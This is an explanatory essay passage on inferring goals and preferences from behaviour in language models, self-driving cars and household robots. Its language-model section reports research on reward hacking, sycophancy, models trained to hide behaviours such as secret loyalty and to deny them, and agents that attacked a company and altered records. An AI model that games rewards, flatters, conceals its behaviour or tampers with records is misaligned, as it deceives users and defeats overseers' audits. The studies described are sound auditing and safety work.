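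Phi 4's daily discount factor of 0.20 probably arose because the model didn't solve the problem the way the formula assumes. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Phi 4 would rather have 21 cents today than a dollar tomorrow. Working out the lowest wage to accept takes a difficult calculation, and some of the models even accepted wages below the unemployment benefit, which no amount of impatience can justify. Fitting a discount factor to these choices turns the model's errors into an apparent preference, just as the commuter's misjudgement of the traffic could be mistaken for a preference for quiet streets.

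## Reconstructing the objective a trained model has learned

Researchers can test inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by training a language model on a reward they chose, applying IRL to the model's replies, and comparing the recovered reward with the one they used. They can't check the discount factor that Cook and colleagues fitted to Phi 4, because its true value is unknown. An observer who infers what a person wants has the same problem.

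Most of this work studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores replies, to match people's judgements of which replies are better. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly. The reward model supplies the task reward, so anyone with a copy can check a reconstruction against it.

However, a model may not have learned to favour what its training rewarded. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but mostly learned to move right. A method that inferred from its behaviour that it favoured coins would match the known reward but be wrong about the agent.

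### Recovering a reward for inoffensive text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M. The task reward came from a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, with higher rewards for less toxic text. For each prompt, the method takes a completion $o^+$ from the model after RLHF and a completion $o^-$ from the model before it. It then learns a reward

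$$\hat R(o)=w^{\top}h(o)+b$$

where $h(o)$ is the list of numbers by which the original language model represents the text. If $x=\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$, the loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when it is negative, so a pair ranked the wrong way round counts double.

The researchers tested the recovered rewards on 500 comments, half of them labelled toxic. The paper's abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences, and its main text gives 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

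This accuracy doesn't show that the method found the model's objective, or even the reward that trained it. A recovered reward identical to the training reward would match the classifier even where the classifier is wrong. The larger model's recovered reward matched the classifier on only 72.0% of the test comments, while labelling every comment harmless would have matched it on about 64%. In 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward was right and the classifier was wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues take this as a sign of better toxicity detection, which it may be, but it also means that the recovered reward differs from the one used in training.

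The choice of data may explain the difference. The best results seem to come from labelled comments that stood in for the output of a perfectly trained model. A network that learns from such comments can recognise toxicity regardless of how the language model behaves. When the researchers used output from models that RLHF had barely changed, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test comment as harmless. They suggest that IRL can therefore reveal failed training, although comparing the toxicity of the output before and after training would be a simpler test.

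One training run produced 60 reward models, one for each pass of training. Eight of them were about equally good at classifying comments, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues call this ambiguity "a strength", because each version could reflect a different human preference and a developer can choose between them. But all the versions came from the same data, so their differences aren't evidence that people differ. Choosing the version she likes best also doesn't tell a developer which one describes the language model.

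*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), later work by some of the same researchers, measures this ambiguity. It estimates a probability distribution over the reward's weights and updates it with successive batches of pairs. If the distribution narrows, fewer reward functions remain plausible. But the method fixes the assumed sensitivity in advance, and, as with the commuter's 1,000 trips, a narrower distribution doesn't show that this number is right. The researchers therefore add other checks. They insert irrelevant keywords into prompts, which should make a sound reward less certain, whereas one that relies on a shortcut becomes overconfident. They also retrain the original model on the recovered reward, and report that toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

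*Learning from Failures* (2025) takes a different approach to the same ambiguity, concentrating on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It reports better results than standard IRL on detoxified models. Focusing on these pairs makes sense because nearly every candidate reward ranks the easy ones correctly.

### From two models to one reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, want to find and repair reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, for instance by padding its answers. They assume that training changed the model in the following way:

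$$\pi_E(\tau\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R(x,\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_E$ are the model before and after training, $\tau$ is a reply to the prompt $x$, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose that before training a model gave a long answer to some question 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, and that after training it gives each half the time. The odds of a long answer have risen fourfold, so the long answer must have been worth $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$, more than the short one.

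Nobody can list every possible reply to work out $Z(x)$, so the method, IR3, gets at the reward indirectly.

1. It collects replies to the same prompts from both models, and places one reply from the trained model among four from the original.
2. A separate network learns to pick out the trained model's reply. It gives each reply a score $R$ and chooses reply $i$ with probability $e^{R_i}/\sum_j e^{R_j}$. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels out, and the score serves as the recovered reward.
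3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data with a few active features at a time, splits the score into a sum $\sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$. Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $\omega_i$ is how much it adds.
4. The method compares each feature's contribution in known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution, and flags features that are more than two standard deviations higher.
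5. The language model then gets further training that discourages the flagged features.

Beigi and colleagues tested the first two steps with five known reward models, which is a more direct check than accuracy on human labels. The recovered and true rankings of replies had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.89, and both rewards scored the same reply higher in 84% to 88% of pairs.

The researchers also retrained the original model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the model trained on the true reward 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. But in a comparison of methods, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward network, reached 49.6%, compared with 48.1% for IR3. So an observer can copy a model's behaviour very closely without an explicit account of its objective, and a good copy is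 only weak evidence that such an account is right.

The flagged features were more useful for detecting and repairing hacking. IR3 ranked a hacked reply above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, while the original reward score did so 68% to 72% of the time. For padded answers, IR3 did so 88% of the time, compared with 79% for measuring length alone. The table shows two of the repair tests. In the first, the gap is the difference between the score the model was trained on and a score for true quality, so a smaller gap means less hacking.

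| Repair | Gap between the scores | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| InfoRM, the best rival method | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Leave flagged features out of the reward | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Penalise flagged features | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap their total contribution | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Train on the model's own cleanest replies | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Penalising the flagged features slightly raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests, from 89.8% to 91.2%, so it didn't make the model less careful. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

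According to the IR3 paper, the method doesn't need to recover the exact training reward, only one that explains how the behaviour changed. That is enough for repairs, but it doesn't fully determine what the model favours. If the original model could have produced every reply that the trained one gives, some reward fits the formula perfectly, even if the change was an accident of training. Such a reward resembles the goal of Armstrong and Mindermann's commuter, who wants only to do exactly what she does. A preference that was equally strong before and after training cancels out, so IR3 would miss an unchanged aversion to tedious work that the model had picked up from its original text. Adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt fits the data equally well, so the data can't show which of two questions a model would rather answer. Because the method scores each reply as a whole,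 it also can't distinguish a liking for long answers from a liking for something that long answers bring about.

### Trade-offs in polite speech

A single score can also hide a conflict between goals. Someone whose friend has baked a terrible cake may want to be truthful, kind, and seen as both. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people to estimate how language models balance these goals. It gives each possible remark $u$ the utility

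$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}\ln P(s\mid u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid u]+\omega_{\text{pre}}\ln P(\phi\mid u)$$

where $s$ is the speaker's true opinion in stars, from 1 to 5. The first term is high if the remark lets the listener work out the true rating, and the second if it makes the listener expect a good one. The third is high if the remark gives the impression the speaker wants to give, where $\phi$ runs from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The speaker chooses remarks in the Boltzmann-rational way.

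Suppose the cake deserves one star. On hearing "terrible", the listener puts an 80% chance on one star and 20% on two. "Not amazing" leaves one to four stars equally likely. "Terrible" scores −0.22 for information and 1.2 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.39 and 2.5. If we ignore the third goal and the other two weights add up to 1, the speaker will favour "terrible" only if she gives information a weight above about 0.53. We can therefore infer her weights from her choices over many cakes and ratings.

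Murthy and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI eight possible remarks to choose from, in random order, and separately asked which ratings each remark could truthfully describe. Models that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than those that didn't, meaning that they aimed to appear more informative. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the weights in the expected directions, but much further than the same goals had shifted people's weights. On data not used for fitting, the inferred weights had half the error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 against 0.06), so they do carry information, but comparing them with a rival explanation of the choices would have been a harder test.

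The researchers also looked for a pattern they associate with sycophancy, in which a speaker wants to appear kind but gives little weight to being kind or informative. They found it in models they had told to make someone feel good. This diagnosis is more specific than a single flattery score, but they still need to test it on models trained to be sycophantic.

A further experiment used eight training runs that combined two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training algorithms. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. Some of a model's priorities may therefore be in place before this last stage of training. But both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether those priorities came from the text they were first trained on.

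The three goals come from research on people, and Murthy and colleagues accept that other goals may describe language models better. A model might choose "not amazing" simply because people often write it about bad cakes. The fitting procedure would still use that choice to assign weights to truth, kindness and appearances.

### Evidence from inside the model and from its own words

Internal evidence could help to separate such a habit from a goal. IR3 doesn't provide it, because its sparse autoencoder finds features in the network that scores replies, not in the language model under study. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools that do read the language model's internal representations. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the versions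 learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Further training then taught them all not to admit it.

The investigator was an AI agent that didn't know which behaviour a version had. It questioned the version, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the version was to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

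Tools that read or altered internal representations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of version. With a tool that added a pattern to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest, the investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

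Despite these results, the internals may still contain the relevant information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't pick out the useful part of its output, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. A more capable investigator might do better. But internal evidence can mislead any investigator, because a feature that responds to flattery may show only that the model recognises flattery, not that it tends to flatter.

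What a model writes about itself can also mislead. Training against confession made the 56 versions much less likely to admit their behaviours, but they still showed those behaviours more than the original Llama did. The reasoning a model writes before it acts may be more informative because it often contains the plan the model then follows, but training can shape that reasoning too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses messages and written reasoning to explain an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. It concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how an automated test scored them, not to steal its answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the agents under investigation had altered some of the records.

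### Testing methods on planted preferences

In AuditBench, the researchers know the right answer and the investigator doesn't, as a fair test of these methods requires. But every version has something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than it would be for a developer who has to decide which guess to act on.

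Results can also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on versions that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On versions that had learned it from conversations, the tool helped much less, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger training. A method that has succeeded only on the easier versions may therefore fail on a preference that arose by accident during ordinary training.

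Naming a behaviour is also easier than finding out whether the model favours it for its own sake. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model to write long answers, rewarding one for length itself and the other for users' thanks, which in training would follow only long answers. A third copy would get neither reward. Investigators who didn't know which copy was which would then predict how each would answer a user who thanks people only for short replies. Those who merely extrapolated from past behaviour would expect long answers from both rewarded copies, while those who had identified the copies' goals would expect the second to switch to short ones.

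Even then, knowing the planted reward wouldn't be enough to determine who was right, because the second copy might have come to favour length for its own sake, just as Langosco and colleagues' agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. The researchers would have to score the predictions against what the copies did, in enough new situations to tell whether a correct prediction reflected a settled preference or was a lucky guess.

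## Driving: what people want from a car besides arriving

The reward used to train a driverless car is usually easier to inspect than a language model's, because designers write it themselves as a sum of a few terms. These terms typically reward progress or speed and penalise collisions and traffic violations. They tend to leave out things that passengers and other road users notice, such as how hard the car brakes, how much room it gives a cyclist, whether it lets others merge, and whether it is assertive enough to get through a busy junction. An agent that maximises such a reward will give up any amount of comfort or courtesy for a little more progress.

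### Faults in the rewards that designers write

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. They list eight things that matter in a drive: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. Common official measures, such as miles per collision, cover only two of these.

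At least 13 of the 19 rewards also gave points for driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are only means to good driving. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score.

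Suppose a reward function gives a car one point for each per cent of a 10-kilometre route it completes and subtracts 30 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 20 points, which is more than the zero points for staying parked. Raising the penalty to 150 points makes crashing halfway worse than staying parked, because the crash now scores −100. But the car would still set out whenever it had a better than even chance of arriving, which means accepting a crash every 15 kilometres. The penalty would have to be a million points for the car to drive only when it expected at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes.

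Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Under even the strictest one, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An agent that can't drive yet and loses a million points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty as the agent improves. All eight teams that described their reward design to them had instead adjusted the numbers until the agent drove acceptably. These penalties partly reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn, so they are poor evidence of how the designers would weigh a crash against a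 delay.

Some newer planners do start from a system that can already drive, including those in *Drive As You Like* (2025) and in the work of Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the existing planner to people's preferences. One of the rewards in *Drive My Way* is

$$R=w_s R_{\text{safety}}+w_e R_{\text{efficiency}}+w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term is 1 if the car is more than a set number of seconds from a collision, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term approaches 1 as the car nears a preferred speed. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The reward has no term for courtesy and no separate penalty for a crash.

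The reward would also do badly on the test of risk. In a version with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, a smooth drive earns close to 1 point per step and a parked car about 0.65. If a crash ended the drive with no further penalty, driving would earn more on average over a trip than staying parked, even with a two-in-three chance of crashing halfway. This probably did little harm, because the planner had already learned to avoid collisions by imitating an expert. Its success rate in simulated traffic rose from about 66% to 71% after the adjustment. But that would mean the car's caution comes mostly from the earlier training, and the reward would do little to restore it if further training weakened it.

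Passengers' experience is hard to reduce to a formula. Knox and colleagues point out that a passenger can be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the driver had seen the danger all along. Surveys could measure that experience, but people don't always report it accurately. Whether a passenger uses the same service again may be better evidence, because it is a revealed preference.

### Being driven is different from driving

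Designers could also try to fill the gaps in a reward by learning from how each passenger drives. This assumes that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a simulator through 14 situations, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at a junction. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery, smoothed the steering, and didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own.

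The researchers scored how defensive each style was from measurements such as following distance and speed in turns. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. Most chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but they were often wrong about which one was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style. One student thought the car left too much room when it was replaying that student's own drive.

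The study had only 15 students, most of them under 25. The statistical tests treated their ratings, about 60 in total, as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference between the students' preferred and actual driving styles was clear in only two of the four tasks. In another, the students had driven very cautiously and on average preferred a bolder car. They could choose only among the styles offered, and the simulator didn't let them feel the car brake or turn.

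A person can want a gentler ride as a passenger than she gives as a driver, even if her preferences are the same in both roles. She knows when she is about to brake, but not when another driver is, so a following distance that feels comfortable when she drives can alarm her as a passenger. A single reward function could describe her preferences in both roles if it included a term for uncertainty about braking. But an observer who has only watched her drive can't estimate that term, because it is always zero when she is in control.

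Later studies differ on whether people want a car to drive the way they do. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in their lane, found that only some people did. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and a car that failed to adjust its position for oncoming vehicles could lose its passengers' trust. A reward for staying in the centre of the lane would discourage this adjustment. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites considerable research in which people preferred their own style, but also notes that most drivers don't know which settings they would want in an automated car.

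### Planners that imitate one person

*Drive My Way* nevertheless learns a person's long-term preferences from how she drives. Its researchers asked 30 drivers about their background and driving habits, then had each of them drive through 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network turned each driver's questionnaire into a list of numbers $z_p$, and another turned a short stretch of driving into a list $z_b$. Training made the two lists similar if they came from the same driver and different if they didn't, by minimising

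$$\mathcal{L}^m=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_p^m,z_b^m)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_p^j,z_b^m)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $m$ is the driver, $j$ runs over all the drivers, sim measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates the drivers. The loss is small when a stretch of driving matches its own driver's questionnaire much better than anybody else's. The planner then takes the numbers from the questionnaire as input and makes small corrections to the speed and steering that the original planner proposes, much as MEReQ adds a residual to an existing policy. Its reward is higher the more closely its actions resemble the driver's.

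The researchers trained the planner on 25 of the drivers, kept five for testing, and report detailed results for two drivers from each group. The table's first measure is how often the planner's driving fell into the right cluster when the researchers sorted drivers by style. For the second, ten people rated from 1 to 10 how similar the planner's driving was to the driver's own. The rival method describes each driver only by how she weighs speed against comfort.

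| | Driver 1 (in training) | Driver 2 (in training) | Driver 3 (new) | Driver 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cluster, *Drive My Way* | 92% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| Right cluster, rival method | 42% | 58% | 25% | 33% |
| Similarity, *Drive My Way* | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, rival method | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The planner imitates these four people well, but neither measure shows whether they would enjoy the ride, and Basu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would. For the new drivers, the planner had only their questionnaire answers, so it could easily choose a fast driving style for a cautious person because people with similar answers drove fast.

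Passengers can also instruct the car, for example by saying they are late for work. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to translate instructions into reward weights and safety thresholds, which experts then reviewed and corrected. Under aggressive instructions, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second and completed 67.4% of its routes successfully, compared with 6.2 metres per second and 71.6% under conservative ones. In scenarios that required emergency braking, an aggressive instruction reduced Driver 1's overall driving score from 95.1 to 84.0. A passenger who says she is late hasn't said how much extra risk she would accept, so the weights are GPT-5's expert-corrected guess rather than an inference from her choices.

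Part of the difficulty is a lack of suitable data. *Drive As You Like* writes preferences directly into its rewards because many datasets don't record drivers' styles. *StyleDrive* (2025) instead adds behaviour and style labels to real-world driving data, and reports that planners given this information drove more like people. But these labels describe how people drove, which isn't evidence of how they would like to be driven.

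A planner could use people's choices between rides to learn what they want besides arriving. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) develops methods for learning rewards from such comparisons, because people's demonstrations are often poor guides to what they want. Each comparison provides little information, so the methods select the questions expected to provide the most. For example, a passenger might compare a ride that passes a cyclist closely with one that waits for more room. An observer could vary the wait to find out how long she would accept for the extra room.

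### What half a metre is worth

Suppose developers test a planner in simulation. It can overtake a cyclist at once with a metre of clearance, or wait behind and then pass with a metre and a half. The developers vary the wait and find that the planner will wait up to 2 seconds for the extra half metre. They then let passengers compare rides that differ in the same way, and find that the passengers will accept a wait of up to 5 seconds. Because the developers inferred both preferences by the same method, they can compare them directly.

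The table shows how often each would choose to wait if their choices are Boltzmann-rational with a sensitivity of 1 per second.

| Wait for the extra half metre | Planner waits | Passengers would wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 73% | 98% |
| 3.5 seconds | 18% | 82% |
| 8 seconds | 0.2% | 5% |

The planner usually does what its passengers want on a wide road where a gap in the oncoming traffic soon appears. It also does so on a road so busy that nobody would wait. The difference between its choices and their preferences matters most when the wait is between 2 and 5 seconds, as it might be on a country lane that the car has never used. A planner tested only on wide roads could pass thousands of cyclists to everyone's satisfaction, then pass them too closely for its passengers' liking once it reached the lane.

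The gap may mean that passengers give less weight to delay than the planner does, rather than more weight to clearance. To check this, the developers could measure how long each would wait for something else, such as gentler braking. If passengers would also wait two and a half times as long as the planner for that, the simplest explanation is that they give delay less weight. The developers should then reduce the penalty for delay instead of increasing the reward for clearance. Otherwise, the planner will still give delay too much weight everywhere except around cyclists. Passengers might also misjudge the clearance from inside the car, just as the commuter might misjudge the traffic.

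The two trade-offs also don't show whether the passengers or the planner value distance from the cyclist for its own sake. Passengers may want the cyclist to be safe, or they may want to avoid a fright or an insurance claim. The planner may have learned to keep its distance because training rewarded it for staying several seconds away from a collision.

To separate these explanations, the developers could put the cyclist behind a solid barrier. Passengers who want the half metre only for safety would no longer wait for it, while those who find any close pass unpleasant still would. The half metre protects the cyclist more on an icy road, so passengers concerned with safety might wait 12 seconds for it there. If the developers made the planner willing to wait up to 5 seconds instead of 2, it would match the passengers on ordinary roads, but it would wait needlessly beside the barrier and not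 long enough on the ice. To handle both cases, it would have to learn why passengers want the clearance.

### How much drivers care about each other

Some of the passengers' 5 seconds may be for the cyclist's sake. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate this kind of concern from the way people drive. They use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone divides rewards between herself and another person. It enters a driver's total reward as an angle $\varphi$:

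$$g_1=\cos(\varphi)\,r_1+\sin(\varphi)\,r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the driver's own reward and $r_2$ is the other driver's. When $\varphi$ is 0° she cares only about herself, at 45° she counts both equally, and at 90° she cares only about the other driver. At −45° she is competitive and wants to do better than the other driver. Dividing by $\cos(\varphi)$ gives Villin and Dimitrakakis's formula for two people, with $\tan(\varphi)$ as the altruism weight.

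Suppose a driver can drop back to let another car merge, which would delay her by 2 seconds and save the other driver 5. She gains from doing so if $5\sin(\varphi)$ is more than $2\cos(\varphi)$, which means her angle $\varphi$ is above about 22°. If she closes the gap instead, her angle is presumably below that.

Schwarting and colleagues first used IRL to learn what drivers on an American highway generally wanted for themselves. Then, for each possible angle, they predicted how two cars would move if each driver responded as well as possible to the other. The most likely angle is the one whose prediction comes closest to the paths the cars actually took. The researchers tested this method on 92 recorded merges. The table shows the average squared error in the predicted positions, relative to the simplest method.

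| Assumption about the drivers | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Each treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| They respond to each other, but care only about themselves | 0.947 |
| Each has one angle for the whole merge | 0.821 |
| Each has an angle that can change during the merge | 0.753 |

The paper's main result is a 25% reduction in error. About 5 points of that come from modelling the drivers as responding to each other, before social value orientation is added. Because the errors are squared, the typical error in distance fell by only about 13%, which is still useful for a car that has to predict whether another driver will let it in.

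It is less clear that the angle measures a lasting concern for others. In one merge, a driver on the highway seemed selfish after 2 seconds, more generous after 5, when the driver dropped back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. A stable preference is unlikely to change that fast. The driver may have been avoiding a collision or may have noticed the other car late, and either can appear as a brief increase in generosity in a model that lets the angle change over time. The improvement from a single fixed angle is better evidence of a stable difference between drivers, although it is also based on only a few seconds of each person's driving.

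Merging drivers were also more competitive than those already on the highway. Most people do both at different times, so the angle probably depends partly on the driver's position in traffic. It can be estimated only when two cars affect each other. In a simulated merge where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was imprecise before the cars interacted, became accurate while they did, and drifted away from 80° afterwards.

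### When passengers and other road users disagree

Designers can also set such an angle for the car itself. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) adds a courtesy term to the car's objective and limits the angle to 45°, so the car never gives that term more weight than its own interests. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) allows up to 90°, because its car should yield to pedestrians when necessary. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that some point between the two extremes is best for traffic as a whole.

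A considerate car can put its passengers at a disadvantage. According to *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, some studies have found that people take advantage of automated cars because they know the cars will avoid risks. If every driver at a junction expects the car to give way, its passengers may wait a long time. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the passenger could choose the angle, or that the car could become more competitive when merging.

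Letting passengers choose creates a problem for other road users. Suppose the extra half metre is worth 10 seconds to the cyclist. A passenger who values it at 1 second for her own comfort and has an altruism of 0.4 would wait up to $1+0.4\times10=5$ seconds. A selfish passenger with the same taste for comfort would wait up to 1 second. A planner that learned each passenger's preferences perfectly would therefore give the cyclist less room when the selfish passenger was in the car, and the cyclist would have no say.

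One remedy is to require the car to meet a fixed standard and personalise only the choices that remain. Schwarting and colleagues' planner keeps its safety constraints whatever angle it uses, and designers could similarly set a minimum clearance and let passengers decide only how much more room to give. Somebody still has to set that minimum. Knox and colleagues count cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in the car's reward, but had found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves all of them.

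Crash dilemmas are the most extreme form of this conflict. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whose lives a driverless car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave such dilemmas to three versions of the language model GPT-4o. They had trained one on economic games to maximise its own payoff, and another on the same kinds of games to balance its payoff against doing what would be right if everyone did it. The third had no extra training.

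Both trained versions endorsed saving more lives, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car that would do so when family members were at risk. The moral version's preference stayed the same whoever was in the car. The version without this added training consistently put others before itself, which Lu and colleagues suggest may come from its general training to be helpful and harmless.

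These results indicate that preferences trained in simple games can carry over to very different questions. They also show that asking whether someone approves of a rule isn't enough, because two agents can endorse the same rule but differ over whether they would ride in a car that follows it. But the experiment isn't evidence of what people want, because the researchers chose which preferences to train into the models. A language model also doesn't have a family or buy cars, so even its purchasing decisions are stated preferences. Its answers don't predict what a driving planner would do either, unless the planner is built on the same model and reasons about the situation in the same way.

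The dilemmas also leave out most of what makes driving decisions difficult. A car rarely has to choose between two certain deaths, but it often has to decide how much time to give up to slightly reduce someone's risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* comes closer by varying how likely the driver and a pedestrian are to be injured. To learn how someone would want a car to pass a cyclist, an observer would also have to vary the delay and use far smaller risks than a typical dilemma does.

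## Robots: unstated preferences in shared spaces

A car maker can test a planner on thousands of simulated streets, but few people will answer hundreds of comparison questions before a household robot can wash their dishes. The robot starts with some evidence of their preferences, because they have already arranged their home to suit themselves. MEReQ and residual reward models use people's interventions and comparisons to learn what a task reward leaves out, often after a robot has made a mistake. A robot that could infer preferences from the state of a room might avoid some of those mistakes.

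### What an intact vase shows

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns a point for each dish it serves and does better by being quick. It might knock over glasses, keep serving through a power cut, or split one dish into several to earn more points. Designers tend to forget the preferences this behaviour violates because people are used to having them satisfied and rarely need to state them.

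A common suggestion is that the robot should change as little as possible while doing its task. This rule discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. If its owner wants coffee, the robot might buy a cup rather than disturb the water supply and the coffee machine at home.

Shah and Krasheninnikov instead infer preferences from the state of the room when the robot starts acting. Suppose a woman sends her robot to a door, and the shortest path would break a vase. If she wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it by now, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The vase is intact, so she has presumably been careful, and the robot should go around it. Similarly, a basket of apples near a tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked. Dust on the vase shows much less about what she wants, because it settles without any effort from her and would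 be there under most of the reward functions she might have.

To turn this into an algorithm, they assume that she acted in a Boltzmann-rational way for $T$ steps before the robot arrived. The robot then looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make the present state $s_0$ most probable:

$$P(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

Ordinary IRL learns from a recorded path $\tau$. Here the robot has no such record, so it sums the probabilities of all the paths that could have led to the room as it now appears.

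The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the vase could have been broken. Suppose a careless owner would knock it over on 10% of her walks past it, while a careful one never would. After 20 walks, a careless owner's vase has only a 12% chance of being intact, so a robot that began with even odds should be 89% sure that she is careful. If the vase stands in a far corner, where the risk is 0.1% per walk, the robot should be just over 50% sure after 20 walks. If the risk is 10% but she moved in today and has passed the vase only once, it should be 53% sure, so the robot also needs to know how long she has lived there.

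Shah and Krasheninnikov tested the method only in small simulated grids. One grid had a vase far from the owner's usual path, and the method learned little from the vase's survival, for the reason just given. The simulated robot also knew the effect of every action in advance. In a real home, a robot would have to learn how easily things break before it could work out what must have happened, and it can't learn that from one look at a room. Several people may have shaped the room, and after a few weeks the robot will have shaped it too, so an intact vase may show only that the robot has been going around it.

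The inferred preferences can also conflict with a command. When the owner of a messy room tells the robot to tidy up, the state of the room suggests that she doesn't mind the mess. In these tests, the robot added the inferred reward to the reward for following the command, using a weight that the researchers chose by hand. They would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask the owner.

A room reflects its owner's errands as well as her lasting wishes. If she had been picking apples, a robot that adopted everything it inferred might start picking them too, even though she had sent it for the post. Shah and Krasheninnikov propose splitting the inferred reward into the task she was doing and a "frame", meaning what she wants to stay unchanged. The robot would follow its own command and her frame. Because people have different tasks but largely the same frame, a robot might be able to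 learn the frame from many people at once.

### What a crowd has in common

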